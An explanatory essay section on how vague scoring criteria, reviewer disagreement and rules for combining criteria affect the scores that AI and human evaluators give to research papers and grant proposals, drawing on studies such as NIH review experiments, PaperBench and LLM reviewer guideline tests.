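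Human experts gave these ratings, and an AI evaluator that learned to match them would have rated the AI ideas higher. Tong and colleagues faced this problem with a second model, Scientific Thinker, which they trained to propose ideas that Scientific Judge would favour. Three language models chose its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation.

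Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past experiments so that they can estimate, without expensive testing, whether an idea will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach, with models trained to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. Untrained models with 8 billion parameters were right only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance under the paper's scoring rule. The trained ones matched or beat larger models such as GPT-5 on one test of newer results. A benchmark result is a firmer target than a citation count, but it measures whether an idea works, and a small adjustment to an old method can win without being original.

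To judge a proposal's originality, an evaluator can name the closest earlier work and describe how the proposal differs from it. Whether the difference matters usually depends on results that don't exist yet, so a single novelty score combines a comparison that others can check with a guess about how the experiments will turn out.

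## What vague criteria do to a score

The reviewers who gave untested AI ideas high ratings for novelty were probably also rating how promising the ideas sounded, and nobody could have seen this from the ratings alone. An AI evaluator can combine different qualities in one score in the same way when its designers leave a criterion undefined. It still has to return a number, so it has to fill in the missing parts of the definition itself.

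### What the evaluator has to supply

Suppose the designers give an evaluator the single-run paper and tell it to "Score its significance from 1 to 10". As with "quality", the evaluator first needs a meaning for "significance", such as influence on other researchers or usefulness to engineers who train models.

Either meaning has several parts, so the evaluator also needs to know how much weight to give each one. Influence on other researchers, for example, depends on the size of the gain, how many people work on the problem and how easily they can adopt the method. The evaluator also needs a scale, because a 7 could mean the paper is better than 70 per cent of all papers, or better than 70 per cent of those at a leading conference, which is a much higher standard.

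A language model may not make these decisions one by one, or in any form a person would recognise. But its scores will rise more with some features of a paper than with others, which amounts to having a meaning, weights and a scale. You can't see any of these from a number alone. Designers can also ask for reasons, but the model may write a sensible justification for a 7 that has little to do with how it arrived at the 7.

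The weights alone can change a score a lot. Suppose the evaluator gives the single-run paper 60 out of 100 for novelty, 30 for rigour, 80 for correctness, 90 for clarity and 50 for contribution. With equal weights, its overall quality score is 62. If rigour counts for half and the other four criteria count equally, the score is 50, and if clarity counts for half instead, it is 72.5. An evaluator that takes the lowest of the five scores as the overall score would return 30. A reader who sees only the final number can't recover the five judgements or the rule that combined them.

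### Leaving things out and letting things in

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, described two general threats to the validity of a score. **Construct underrepresentation** means that the score leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as when a mathematics exam covers only algebra. **Construct-irrelevant variance** means that the score also depends on something else, as when the exam's questions use such difficult English that they also test reading.

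Vague criteria can lead an evaluator to overlook something relevant or count something irrelevant when it scores the single-run paper. An evaluator that takes "rigour" to mean testing on several benchmarks ignores repetition, so it might give the paper an 8. Another might add a point because the introduction is fluent, and it would also take a point away from an equally careful paper written in clumsy English.

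A high correlation with the right construct does not rule out the second fault. Suppose that

score = 0.8 × support + 0.6 × fluency

where "support" is how well the evidence supports the claims, and support and fluency each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The variance of the score is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with support is 0.8, which most developers would be pleased to report. But 36 per cent of the variance comes from fluency. Among papers with equally good evidence, fluency determines the whole order.

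Vague criteria make both faults hard to prove. A critic needs a definition of rigour to show that the score should include repetition or exclude fluency. If the designers had asked for "quality" instead of rigour, they could defend the extra point for fluency, because NeurIPS reviewers rate clarity.

### Two readings of "significance"

Two scorers can disagree badly without either making a mistake. Suppose one reads "significance" as academic influence and the other as practical use, and each scores the same set of papers without error. Their scores will correlate only as strongly as academic influence and practical use do in those papers. If that correlation is 0.3, the scorers can't raise it by working more carefully.

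This is close to no agreement for many decisions. If A and P follow a normal distribution, a paper in the top half for academic influence has a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.60

of being in the top half for practical use. If the two were unrelated, the probability would be 0.50.

Real scorers also make random errors, which lower the correlation further:

observed correlation = 0.3 × √(r₁ × r₂)

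Here r₁ and r₂ are the scorers' reliabilities. If both are 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.24. Organisers who know the reliabilities can reverse the formula, dividing 0.24 by 0.8 to recover 0.3. They can conclude from a result so far below 1 that the scorers are measuring different things, and that asking them to read more carefully would hardly help.

### Why repeated runs hide the reading

Low agreement between people at least gives organisers a warning that a criterion may be vague. Suppose half of a large pool of reviewers read "significance" as academic influence, half read it as practical use, and nobody makes errors. If agreement is 1 between two reviewers who share a reading and 0.3 between two who don't, the average for randomly chosen pairs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. An error-free AI evaluator that always reads the word as academic influence agrees with itself perfectly.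 Its developers could truthfully report that it is more reliable than people, but they would have no sign that the word has a second reading.

Averaging several runs of the evaluator removes random error and leaves the reading as it was. If one run has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k runs:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For the table, we assume that one run has a reliability of 0.5 and that the evaluator interprets "significance" as academic influence, while the organisers wanted it to judge practical use.

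| Runs averaged | Reliability | Correlation with academic influence | Correlation with practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Twenty runs give the organisers a very good measure of a quality they didn't ask for. A group of people with different readings would do better here. If half the reviewers judged practical use and half judged academic influence, their error-free average would correlate (1 + 0.3)/√(2 × 1.3) ≈ 0.81 with each, although nobody chose that mixture.

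Using several models might also produce a mixture of readings of the criteria, but models that learned from much the same text may well share one reading. The average correlation of 0.48 between models at Agents4Science could reflect different readings, random error or both.

### How NIH reviewers scored the same applications

The best-known evidence that people translate the same instructions into different scores comes from a study of NIH grant review that Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. Researchers can't study the records of real reviews, so the team staged its own, following NIH procedure, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that all the applications had eventually received funding. The team counted those funded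 at the first attempt as excellent and those funded only after revision as good.

Pier and colleagues analysed the critiques and scores that reviewers wrote before meeting to discuss the applications. They found no agreement on the quality of the applications in either the scores or the written comments. They also counted the strengths and weaknesses in each critique. Each reviewer turned weaknesses into a score consistently, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

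On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Suppose one reviewer would give a 2 to an application with three weaknesses and a 4 to one with six, while a stricter reviewer would give them a 5 and a 7. Each reviewer is consistent, but if the lenient one scores only the application with six weaknesses and the strict one scores only the application with three, the worse application gets the better score, a 4 against a 5.

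All the reviewers had the same instructions. NIH guidance at the time described a score of 3 as very strong with only some minor weaknesses, and a 5 as strong with at least one moderate weakness. Reviewers still had to decide for themselves which weaknesses were minor and which were moderate.

The disagreement may have causes other than vagueness. A simple count treats a small omission and a fatal flaw alike, so some reviewers may have given a worse score for the same number of weaknesses because the ones they found were more serious. The choice of applications also lowers agreement. If true differences between applications have variance V and reviewers' errors have variance E, agreement is V/(V + E). If both are 1, agreement is 0.5. Among applications that have already passed a selection, V might be only 0.1, and agreement then falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, even with equally careful reviewers.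 The study therefore shows that reviewers struggle to separate good applications from excellent ones, but not that they can't recognise a bad one.

But selection probably doesn't explain everything. In a separate experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not received funding, and agreement was still low on every part of the official rubric. Agreement has been somewhat better elsewhere, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly. For average ratings, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

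The characteristics of reviewers don't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the associations between agreement and factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise were small. Vague criteria could still be a cause, but this finding isn't direct evidence that they are. In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) had already complained that studies of poor agreement usually examined the scores but not the reasons behind them.

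Discussion can create agreement without settling what a criterion means. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from the same research programme using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Members of a panel may have settled on a common standard or deferred to their most confident member. Either way, an organiser who saw only one panel would have thought the scores fairly reliable, and repeated runs of one AI evaluator give the same false reassurance.

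### An author's university in the score

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested whether an AI evaluator's scores depend on who wrote a paper. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score ten research articles from PNAS. They attributed every article to each of 40 invented authors at each of four real universities and repeated each combination 50 times, producing 80,000 scores per prompt. The universities were Harvard and Stanford, which are prestigious, and a less prestigious one in the same state as each, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus.

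The model acted as a journal editor in one prompt and as a specialist reviewer in another. Both times it had to rate "overall scientific quality (novelty, methodological rigor, correctness, clarity, and contribution)" from 1 to 100 and return only the number. The prompts did not define the five criteria or include a rule for combining them.

The editor scored the same article about 1.0 per cent lower, and the reviewer 0.6 per cent lower, when its author was at a less prestigious university. The average scores were 82 and 72, so these penalties are about 0.8 and 0.4 points. An author's gender and race had smaller average effects, of no more than 0.3 per cent. Such small penalties would matter mainly for papers close to a cut-off. Howell and colleagues tested only articles that a leading journal had already accepted, and they expect a larger effect on unpublished papers of uncertain quality.

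Whether this is construct-irrelevant variance depends on what "contribution" means, even though the text was the same each time. If it means the influence the article will have, the author's university is useful information, as it is for a model that forecasts citations. Howell and colleagues call the penalty bias because the affiliation carries no information about the work itself. They are right if the score is meant to judge the work, which is surely what most editors would want, but the prompt didn't rule out a forecast.

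The single number also doesn't show which criteria the penalty affected. The model may have marked down contribution, correctness, or all five criteria slightly. Running each combination 50 times didn't solve this, because it only made the penalty easier to detect.

These results don't show that vagueness caused the penalty, because the criteria were worded the same way in every condition. A model with a detailed rubric might favour Harvard just as much. The closest thing to a test is comparing the two roles, because the reviewer's prompt also included recent abstracts from the field as a guide to its standards.

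| Field | Penalty from the editor | Penalty from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Biological sciences | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Social sciences | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The penalty shrank only in the social sciences. If examples of good work made the model rely less on prestige, the penalty should have shrunk in every field. The two prompts also gave the model different roles, and each field had only three or four articles, so this comparison can't show whether the examples had that effect.

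Removing the authors' names may not be enough to prevent the problem. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles, apparently because it had learned from earlier versions or press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until it could no longer identify them.

### Three criteria, nearly flat scores

Scoring each criterion separately does little to show where a paper is weak if the evaluator gives almost every paper the same scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each review included scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. They sorted the papers by quality using the rating from one human review of each paper, then compared GPT-4o's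 scores with those of the remaining human reviewers.

The human reviewers' scores rose with the rating in the set-aside review. GPT-4o's scores for soundness, presentation and contribution barely rose, and its overall ratings stayed between 6 and 7 for both weak and strong papers. These figures are presumably averages, since the official scale has no 7. On papers that showed little sign of AI writing, GPT-4o's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.96 points for soundness, 1.27 for contribution and 0.48 for presentation, which are large gaps on a four-point scale.

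Vague criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt included ICLR's official reviewer guidelines, and human reviewers separated the papers using the same guidelines. But many of those reviewers had written and received such reviews before, so they knew roughly what the community would call a 2 for soundness. GPT-4o may have lacked that unwritten part of the definition.

GPT-4o may also have failed to find the faults, and even a perfect definition of soundness wouldn't help a model that can't find the error in a proof. The scale could also be partly responsible. Human reviewers at ICLR gave contribution an average of about 2.35, so GPT-4o's typical score was probably around 3.6, which left very little room to give a better paper a higher score.

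Another of the study's experiments counts against general leniency as the explanation for the generous scores. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers, explained the rating scale and told it to accept or reject each paper. It accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted, so it picked out strong papers but set a much higher bar. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it lacked context. For example, the scale describes an 8 only as "Accept, good paper", whereas reviewers regard it as a very good rating. The same model gave scores that were too high and accepted too few papers, which suggests that it had no clear interpretation of the points on the scale.

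The comparison with human reviewers is also imperfect, because a single set-aside review is a noisy measure of quality and the human scores were final scores, recorded after reviewers had seen each other's assessments. Discussion tends to bring reviewers closer together, so these scores probably match the set-aside review more closely than independent scores would. This probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, since 75 to 81 per cent of reviews did not change.

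A direct test of vagueness would keep the model and the papers the same and vary only the criteria, as experiments with guidelines and rubrics do. Newer models may behave quite differently. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 out of 6 at Agents4Science, so language models do not always give high scores.

### When more than one rating is correct

So far each scorer has had one answer in mind, even when two scorers read a word differently. But a careful reviewer may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers to whether the single-run paper is significant. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such rating tasks indeterminate. The usual way to check an AI judge is to combine several human ratings into one supposedly correct answer and count how often the judge agrees with it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this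 method can go wrong when a task has more than one correct answer.

The usual check relies on *forced choice*, in which each rater has to pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues connect the two with the equation

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful, E describes their errors, F describes how they choose when several options seem reasonable, and O is the distribution of forced choices.

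Suppose 100 reviewers judge whether the single-run paper is significant, and none of them makes errors. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 60 think either would do. If those 60 are cautious and choose "yes" one time in ten, the expected number of "yes" answers is 20 + 6 = 26, and the official answer is "no". If they are generous and choose "yes" nine times in ten, the expected number is 20 + 54 = 74, and the official answer is "yes", even though the reviewers' opinion of the paper is the same.

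Forced choices also hide the difference between doubt and opposition. If 26 reviewers thought only "yes" was reasonable and 74 thought only "no" was, the result would again be 26 "yes" answers. Organisers couldn't tell from that count whether most reviewers had rejected the paper or thought either answer was reasonable.

This can lead developers to choose the wrong evaluator. Suppose a conference wants to send a paper to a human expert whenever at least half of its reviewers would accept "yes" as a reasonable answer. The single-run paper qualifies, because 80 of the 100 reviewers would. But if the reviewers are cautious, the official answer is "no". An evaluator that answers "no" would then do better on the check than one that answers "yes", even though "yes" is the answer that would correctly send the paper to the expert. Averaging more human ratings wouldn't help, because the undecided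 reviewers all lean the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether text from another AI system was toxic. The judge they chose by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they chose after allowing for indeterminacy. The test covered one task with a yes-or-no answer, so the loss could be much smaller or larger when models score research papers. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, and "significant" is at least as open to interpretation as "toxic".

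One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. On a ten-point scale, reviewers could give a range instead. If a reviewer gives the single-run paper a range of 5 to 7, an evaluator's score of 6 falls within it, while a 9 falls outside. Ranges would also distinguish real disagreements from apparent ones. Two reviewers who give ranges of 4 to 6 and 6 to 8 could both accept a 6, but if each had to pick a single number, they might have given a 4 and an 8.

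### The case for leaving criteria open

Some vagueness is deliberate and useful. A law that requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed covers fog and ice, which a fixed limit does not. With a vague criterion, an engineer can give the bridge sensor credit for its use by railways, which a checklist of laboratory measurements would miss. A tighter definition reduces one of Messick's threats by keeping irrelevant features out of the score, but it can worsen the other by leaving out something important that nobody thought to list.

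Open criteria also let reviewers use what they know. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study, describes some disagreement as desirable because reviewers have different expertise and none can know a whole field. This fits Kuhn's view that science benefits when researchers weigh the same values differently.

These arguments apply best to a group of experts who can explain their judgments. An editor can ask a reviewer how she understood "significance", and a colleague on the panel can object to her answer. An evaluator that returns only a number gives them no reasoning to question. Running one model 20 times doesn't provide a variety of expertise either.

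Open criteria suit written feedback, such as AAAI's unscored reviews, much better than they suit a ranking. An evaluator that adapts "rigour" to each paper and explains how may give better advice than a fixed checklist could. But a 7 for the bridge sensor and a 7 for a drug trial would then rest on different standards, so an organiser who ranked the two papers by score would be comparing unlike things.

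Organisers who need a ranking can keep some of this flexibility by having the evaluator state how it interprets each criterion before it scores a paper. They can then reject an interpretation they didn't intend. They also need to check that the stated interpretation affects the score, for example by changing "academic influence" to "practical use" in the instructions and seeing whether the ranking changes.

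## Guidelines, rubrics and rules for combining criteria

An evaluator can interpret a vague criterion in its own way, so the obvious fix is to write down what the criterion means. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Three openly available language models rated every paper from 1 to 10 under several sets of instructions. The reference score for each paper was the average of its human ratings.

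### An experiment with reviewing guidelines

The baseline prompt told the model it was an expert reviewer and asked it to rate overall quality, with no criteria. Other prompts added the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, ICLR or ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service for conferences on language processing. The models received each set of guidelines in two forms, the official wording and a list of instructions that ChatGPT made from it.

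Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write checklists from human reviews. Each checklist drew on 30 reviews and had ten questions about signs of a good paper and ten about signs of a bad one. In one condition, the model read the checklist and chose a rating freely. In the other, it had to add a point for each "yes" on a good sign, subtract a point for each "yes" on a bad one, and convert the total to the ten-point scale.

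They measured disagreement by the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( Σ (sᵢ − hᵢ)² / n )

Here sᵢ is the model's rating of paper i, hᵢ is the average human rating and n is the number of papers. A lower figure means closer agreement.

| Instructions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| NeurIPS, official text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
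| ICLR, official text | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| ARR, official text | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Checklist from good reviews, free rating | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Same checklist, added up | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

The official NeurIPS text gave the lowest error with every model. Adding up the checklist to get the rating gave the highest errors, from 3.92 to 4.62 across all the versions Li and colleagues tried. When the models used the same checklists but chose the rating freely, the errors were between 3.06 and 3.69. Li and colleagues conclude that official guidelines help and that strict additive scoring does harm.

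Their claim that the error fell consistently when the models had guidelines is slightly too strong. Two of the 18 results with conference guidelines are worse than the baseline. Both are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had an error of 3.06 without guidelines, 3.18 with the official ARR text and 3.08 with the rewritten NeurIPS text.

### What the error measure rewards

A model can lower its RMSE a great deal without getting any better at telling good papers from bad ones. The squared error splits into two parts:

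RMSE² = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps

The first part depends only on how far the model's ratings are above or below the human ones on average. Suppose the gaps for Qwen3-30B-A3B had a standard deviation of 1.5 both with and without the NeurIPS text. Shrinking the average gap from about 2.7 points to 1.4 would then be enough to produce the improvement from 3.06 to 2.07, even if the model put the papers in exactly the same order.

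If a scorer gave every paper the average human rating, its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the human averages. That is probably below 2, because most ICLR papers end up near the middle of the scale, and an RMSE below 2 would beat every result in the table. Li and colleagues say the model without guidelines often fell back on the mean score in the dataset, but if that were the human mean, its RMSE should have been much lower than 3.06. The rating it gave most often was more likely well above the human average.

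The experiment is decent evidence that guidelines improved level agreement, but weak evidence about rank agreement. Plots for one model suggest that the NeurIPS text spread the model's ratings out more, which would help with ranking, but the study's tables include no correlations.

One sample review suggests how the NeurIPS text may have lowered the ratings. The model gave an ICLR paper a 6, criticised it for having no limitations section, error bars or discussion of harm to society, and referred to numbered questions from a checklist. The same model gave the paper an 8 when it used a checklist based on poor human reviews. The advantage of the NeurIPS guidelines disappeared for all three models when they used ChatGPT's version, which has no numbered questions. If this explanation is right, the NeurIPS text worked partly by making a lenient model find more faults, including omissions that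 ICLR reviewers may not have cared about.

The baseline prompt also lacked an explanation of the rating scale. Every prompt with guidelines included one, from 10 for a strong accept through 6 for a weak accept to 1 for a strong reject. These labels may account for some of the effect that Li and colleagues attribute to the criteria.

### Faults in the checklist

The additive checklist did badly with every model, but it was not a good checklist. Gemini wrote it, every item had the same weight, and some items make no sense as scoring rules. In the version based on good reviews, the bad half includes an item on whether the results support the main claims. A model that followed the instructions would answer "yes" for a sound paper and subtract a point. The same half includes an item on whether there is enough detail to reproduce the work, so a reproducible paper loses another point. The version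 based on middling reviews includes an item on whether the reviewer's summary is accurate, but the model has only the paper.

These slips can't be the main cause, because the checklist based on poor reviews has its questions the right way round and did no better. The conversion to ten points is a more likely culprit. For a total of t, the rating is

rating = 1 + 9 × (t + 10) / 20

before rounding. A paper with eight good marks and two bad ones has a total of 6 and gets 8.2, which rounds to 8, an accept. The formula puts a paper in the middle of the scale only if it has as many bad marks as good ones. Most submissions to a leading conference are competent, and a lenient model will grant them most of the good marks, so the ratings probably came out much too high. Fitting a new conversion to a few hundred papers might remove a large part of the error without changing any of the answers.

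Giving every item equal weight is a separate problem that no conversion can fix. Sharing the source code earns one point, the same as a technically sound approach. The checklist based on poor reviews also counts strong results compared with other methods twice, under two headings. The experiment therefore shows that adding up points from a careless list is worse than letting the model form an overall impression, but not that the same would happen with a list that experts had written and weighted.

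### Where detailed rubrics work

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses much more careful rubrics to test whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. The researchers spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, writing it with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides a requirement into smaller ones, until an expert could check each of the smallest in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, or "leaves".

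A judge marks each leaf as passed (1) or failed (0). The score of every requirement above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

parent score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of a lower requirement and wᵢ its importance relative to its neighbours. Suppose an agent tries to replicate the single-run paper. The main experiment has weight 3 and a smaller follow-up has weight 1. Each has a leaf for correct code (weight 1), a leaf for running it (weight 1) and a leaf for matching the published result (weight 2). The agent writes and runs the main experiment but gets a different result, so that branch scores 2/4, or 0.5. It writes the follow-up and never runs it, which scores 0.25. The total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44 per cent.

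The agent has matched none of the paper's results, so the 44 per cent score measures progress, not the probability that the paper replicates. Starace and colleagues included partial credit because a rubric that counted only matching results would give most agents a score of zero.

A language model judged the leaves one at a time, because a person would need tens of hours to grade one attempt. Compared with human grading of attempts at five papers, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49. F1 falls when the judge passes leaves it should fail or fails leaves it should pass. The judge cost about $66 per attempt.

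Averaging makes sense in PaperBench because its designers built the trees so that an agent that satisfies every requirement below a given one has satisfied that one too. Nobody knows how to build such a tree for the merit of a paper. A paper can be clear, well tested and properly compared with earlier work without being important.

In *REVIEWGROUNDER*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) graded reviews with a rubric of eight headings, including whether the review describes the paper's contribution accurately and whether it backs its criticisms with evidence. For each of about 1,300 ICLR papers, a language model used the paper and a summary of its human reviews to turn the headings into a specific checklist. A review earns 0, 1 or 2 points under each of seven headings and loses up to 2 under the eighth for false or contradictory claims, so totals run from −2 to 14.

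A checklist that names the paper's experiments is harder to satisfy with stock comments such as a request for more datasets. The authors report that their reviewing system, ReviewGrounder, scored higher on this test than systems based on larger models. But the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the checklists, graded the reviews and ran much of ReviewGrounder. The system also received the eight general headings, though not the checklists for each paper. Some of its lead may therefore come from having information about how reviews would be graded.

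A third system does apply detailed criteria to the papers themselves. *RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that uses about 54 criteria for each paper. Forty are the same for every paper, and the rest come from related literature, from published reviews of papers cited by the one under review, and from a trained model. The system writes a short judgement on each criterion. A model trained on past conference decisions then reads all the judgements with the abstract and produces a rating and a decision, without adding the judgements up.

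On 200 ICLR papers from 2025, RubricReviewer predicted the conference's decision correctly 71.0 per cent of the time. The best competing systems scored 66.5 per cent, a difference of nine papers that could easily be luck. ICLR accepts roughly a third of its submissions, so if these 200 were typical, rejecting all of them would have been right about two-thirds of the time. RubricReviewer's mean squared error on ratings was 1.365, against 1.372 for DeepReviewer, a trained system without explicit criteria. The criteria made more difference to the written reviews. RubricReviewer reached the same verdict as the human reviewers on 61.4 per cent of the points they had raised, but on only 40.3 per cent without the criteria.

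The same test illustrates why error alone is a poor guide. A system called AI Scientist had a mean squared error of 5.805, more than four times DeepReviewer's, but each made the right decision on 66.5 per cent of the papers.

### Three papers and three winners

Even with a perfect rubric, conference organisers still have to turn several scores into one decision. Suppose they have one prize and three candidate papers. The first presents a new method tested in a single run, the second is a large replication of a famous psychology experiment, and the third is a careful flood model of one valley. All scores are out of 10.

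| | Importance | Originality | Rigour | Average | Lowest score | Importance, capped by rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 8 | 10 | 4 | **7.3** | 4 | 4 |
| Replication | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 2 | **8** |
| Flood model | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | **6** | 6 |

The same scores produce a different winner under each rule. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so the new method wins on its originality. Taking the lowest score prevents this, and the flood model wins because it has no serious weakness. The last column uses the importance score or the rigour score, whichever is lower. Originality then counts only as far as it makes a paper more important, and the replication wins.

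Weights can change the winner as well. If rigour counts double in the average, the flood model wins with 7.5. But adjusting the weights can't reproduce the result of every rule. Suppose the flood model had a 6 for rigour too, so that its weighted average was always 6. If a is the weight on importance and the three weights add up to 1, the weighted averages of the other two papers add up to 12 + 5a. At least one of them must be 6 or more, so no choice of weights makes the flood model the sole winner. It would still win under the lowest-score rule. So organisers who want to reward papers without a serious weakness may need a different kind of rule.

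As a compromise, the organisers can set a minimum score, or floor, for every criterion, reject any paper that falls below it, and compare the rest by their averages. With a floor of 4, the replication fails on originality and the new method wins. If they raise the floor to 5, the new method also fails, on rigour, and the flood model wins. The winner changes with a one-point difference in the floor, which is within the normal error of most scores.

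Floors also become harsher as a rubric gets longer. If each of ten criteria has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a good paper, and the errors are independent, the chance that the paper fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Averaging the scores partly cancels out such errors. Floors are probably best kept for a few faults that no other strength can make up for, such as invented data.

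### A cap and a floor in official rules

In its March 2025 guidance, the NIH tells reviewers to use the score for the importance of the research as a cap on how good the overall impact score can be. Rigour, feasibility and the team's resources can support the overall score or make it worse, but reviewers must not average the scores. The NIH's reason is that a good approach can't increase the impact of a moderately important project.

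On the NIH scale, where 1 is the best score, a project with a 5 for importance and a 1 for rigour would average 3, but under the cap its overall score can't be better than 5. If the two scores are swapped, the cap has no effect, and reviewers have to judge how much the 5 for rigour should worsen the overall score. The guidance doesn't specify the size of that penalty, so an AI evaluator with the same instructions would have to choose one.

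For finished papers, it may make more sense for rigour to cap the overall score. The NIH has to decide whether a question is worth asking before anyone has the answer, but conference reviewers already have the paper's answer, and if it is wrong, the question's importance matters much less.

In *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026), three language models score each submission from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citations. A submission goes on to human reviewers if its overall average score is at least 3.5 and its average for each criterion is at least 2. Boos calls these thresholds working values, to be adjusted once there are pilot data.

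Averaging scores across models before applying the floor makes the floor weaker. Suppose two models give a clinical study 1 for rigour, which in this rubric means that the design cannot support the conclusions, and the third gives it 4. The average for rigour is 2, so the study clears the floor. If all three models give it 4 on everything else, its overall average is exactly 3.5 and it passes. Passing the study wastes some human reviewers' time but does little other harm, because they judge the paper afresh without seeing the AI scores.

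Boos also lets authors choose a stricter rule in advance. The models may then return a paper without human review if at least two of them score it below 3.5 on the same criterion. This rule would stop the clinical study. It would also stop a paper that two models scored 3 for clarity, even if all its other scores were 5 and its average was 4.7.

### Commensuration bias

Reviewers have always had to combine criteria, usually without a written rule. The philosopher Carole Lee (2015) drew attention to this step in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*. Commensuration means converting different qualities into a single measure. At the time, the NIH told reviewers to weigh the criteria "as they see fit", which allowed the disagreements about weights that Kuhn described.

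One could call a reviewer biased for departing from impartial weighting, for instance by judging some applicants' weaknesses more harshly than others'. Lee is more interested in a bias that can exist even if every reviewer is impartial. She calls a community's weighting biased if, across all its decisions, it works against the goals of science.

Her main example from journals is the preference for new and statistically significant effects. Science needs replications to correct mistakes and null results to keep summaries of the evidence from being exaggerated. But in a survey she cites, 72 per cent of social science editors considered new effects more important than successful replications. In a study of 4,600 papers, the share that reported significant results ranged from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. Each editor's preference may be reasonable,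 but together these preferences distort the record.

For grants, Lee cites a regression on 32,546 NIH applications from 2010. When the score for approach, which covers methods, changed by one point and the other scores stayed the same, the overall score changed by an average of 6.7 points, compared with 1.4 for innovation. Lee notes that 6.7 points is an odd result on a scale from 1 to 9, but the regression probably used the NIH's final scores, which run from 10 to 90. On either scale, approach had nearly five times the effect of innovation.

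This shows what the reviewers did, but it is evidence of bias only if innovation ought to count for more. Lee argues that it should, because the funders say they want creative discoveries. A defender of the reviewers could answer that an innovative project with a poor approach won't discover anything, which is a reasonable argument for letting a poor approach cap the overall score. The regression can't settle that dispute, because it fits a weighted sum to the scores and reviewers may not have been using one.

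Lee lists several remedies. Institutions can tell reviewers how to combine criteria, or drop some criteria, as the journal PLOS ONE did when it asked reviewers to judge soundness and ignore importance. Editors can keep the scores separate and reserve some places for papers that excel on a quality reviewers tend to neglect. They can use coarser scales, so that more papers tie, and break the ties with a stated policy. Several of these remedies need separate scores, so they can't be used with an AI evaluator that returns only a total.

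### Learning the rule from reviewers

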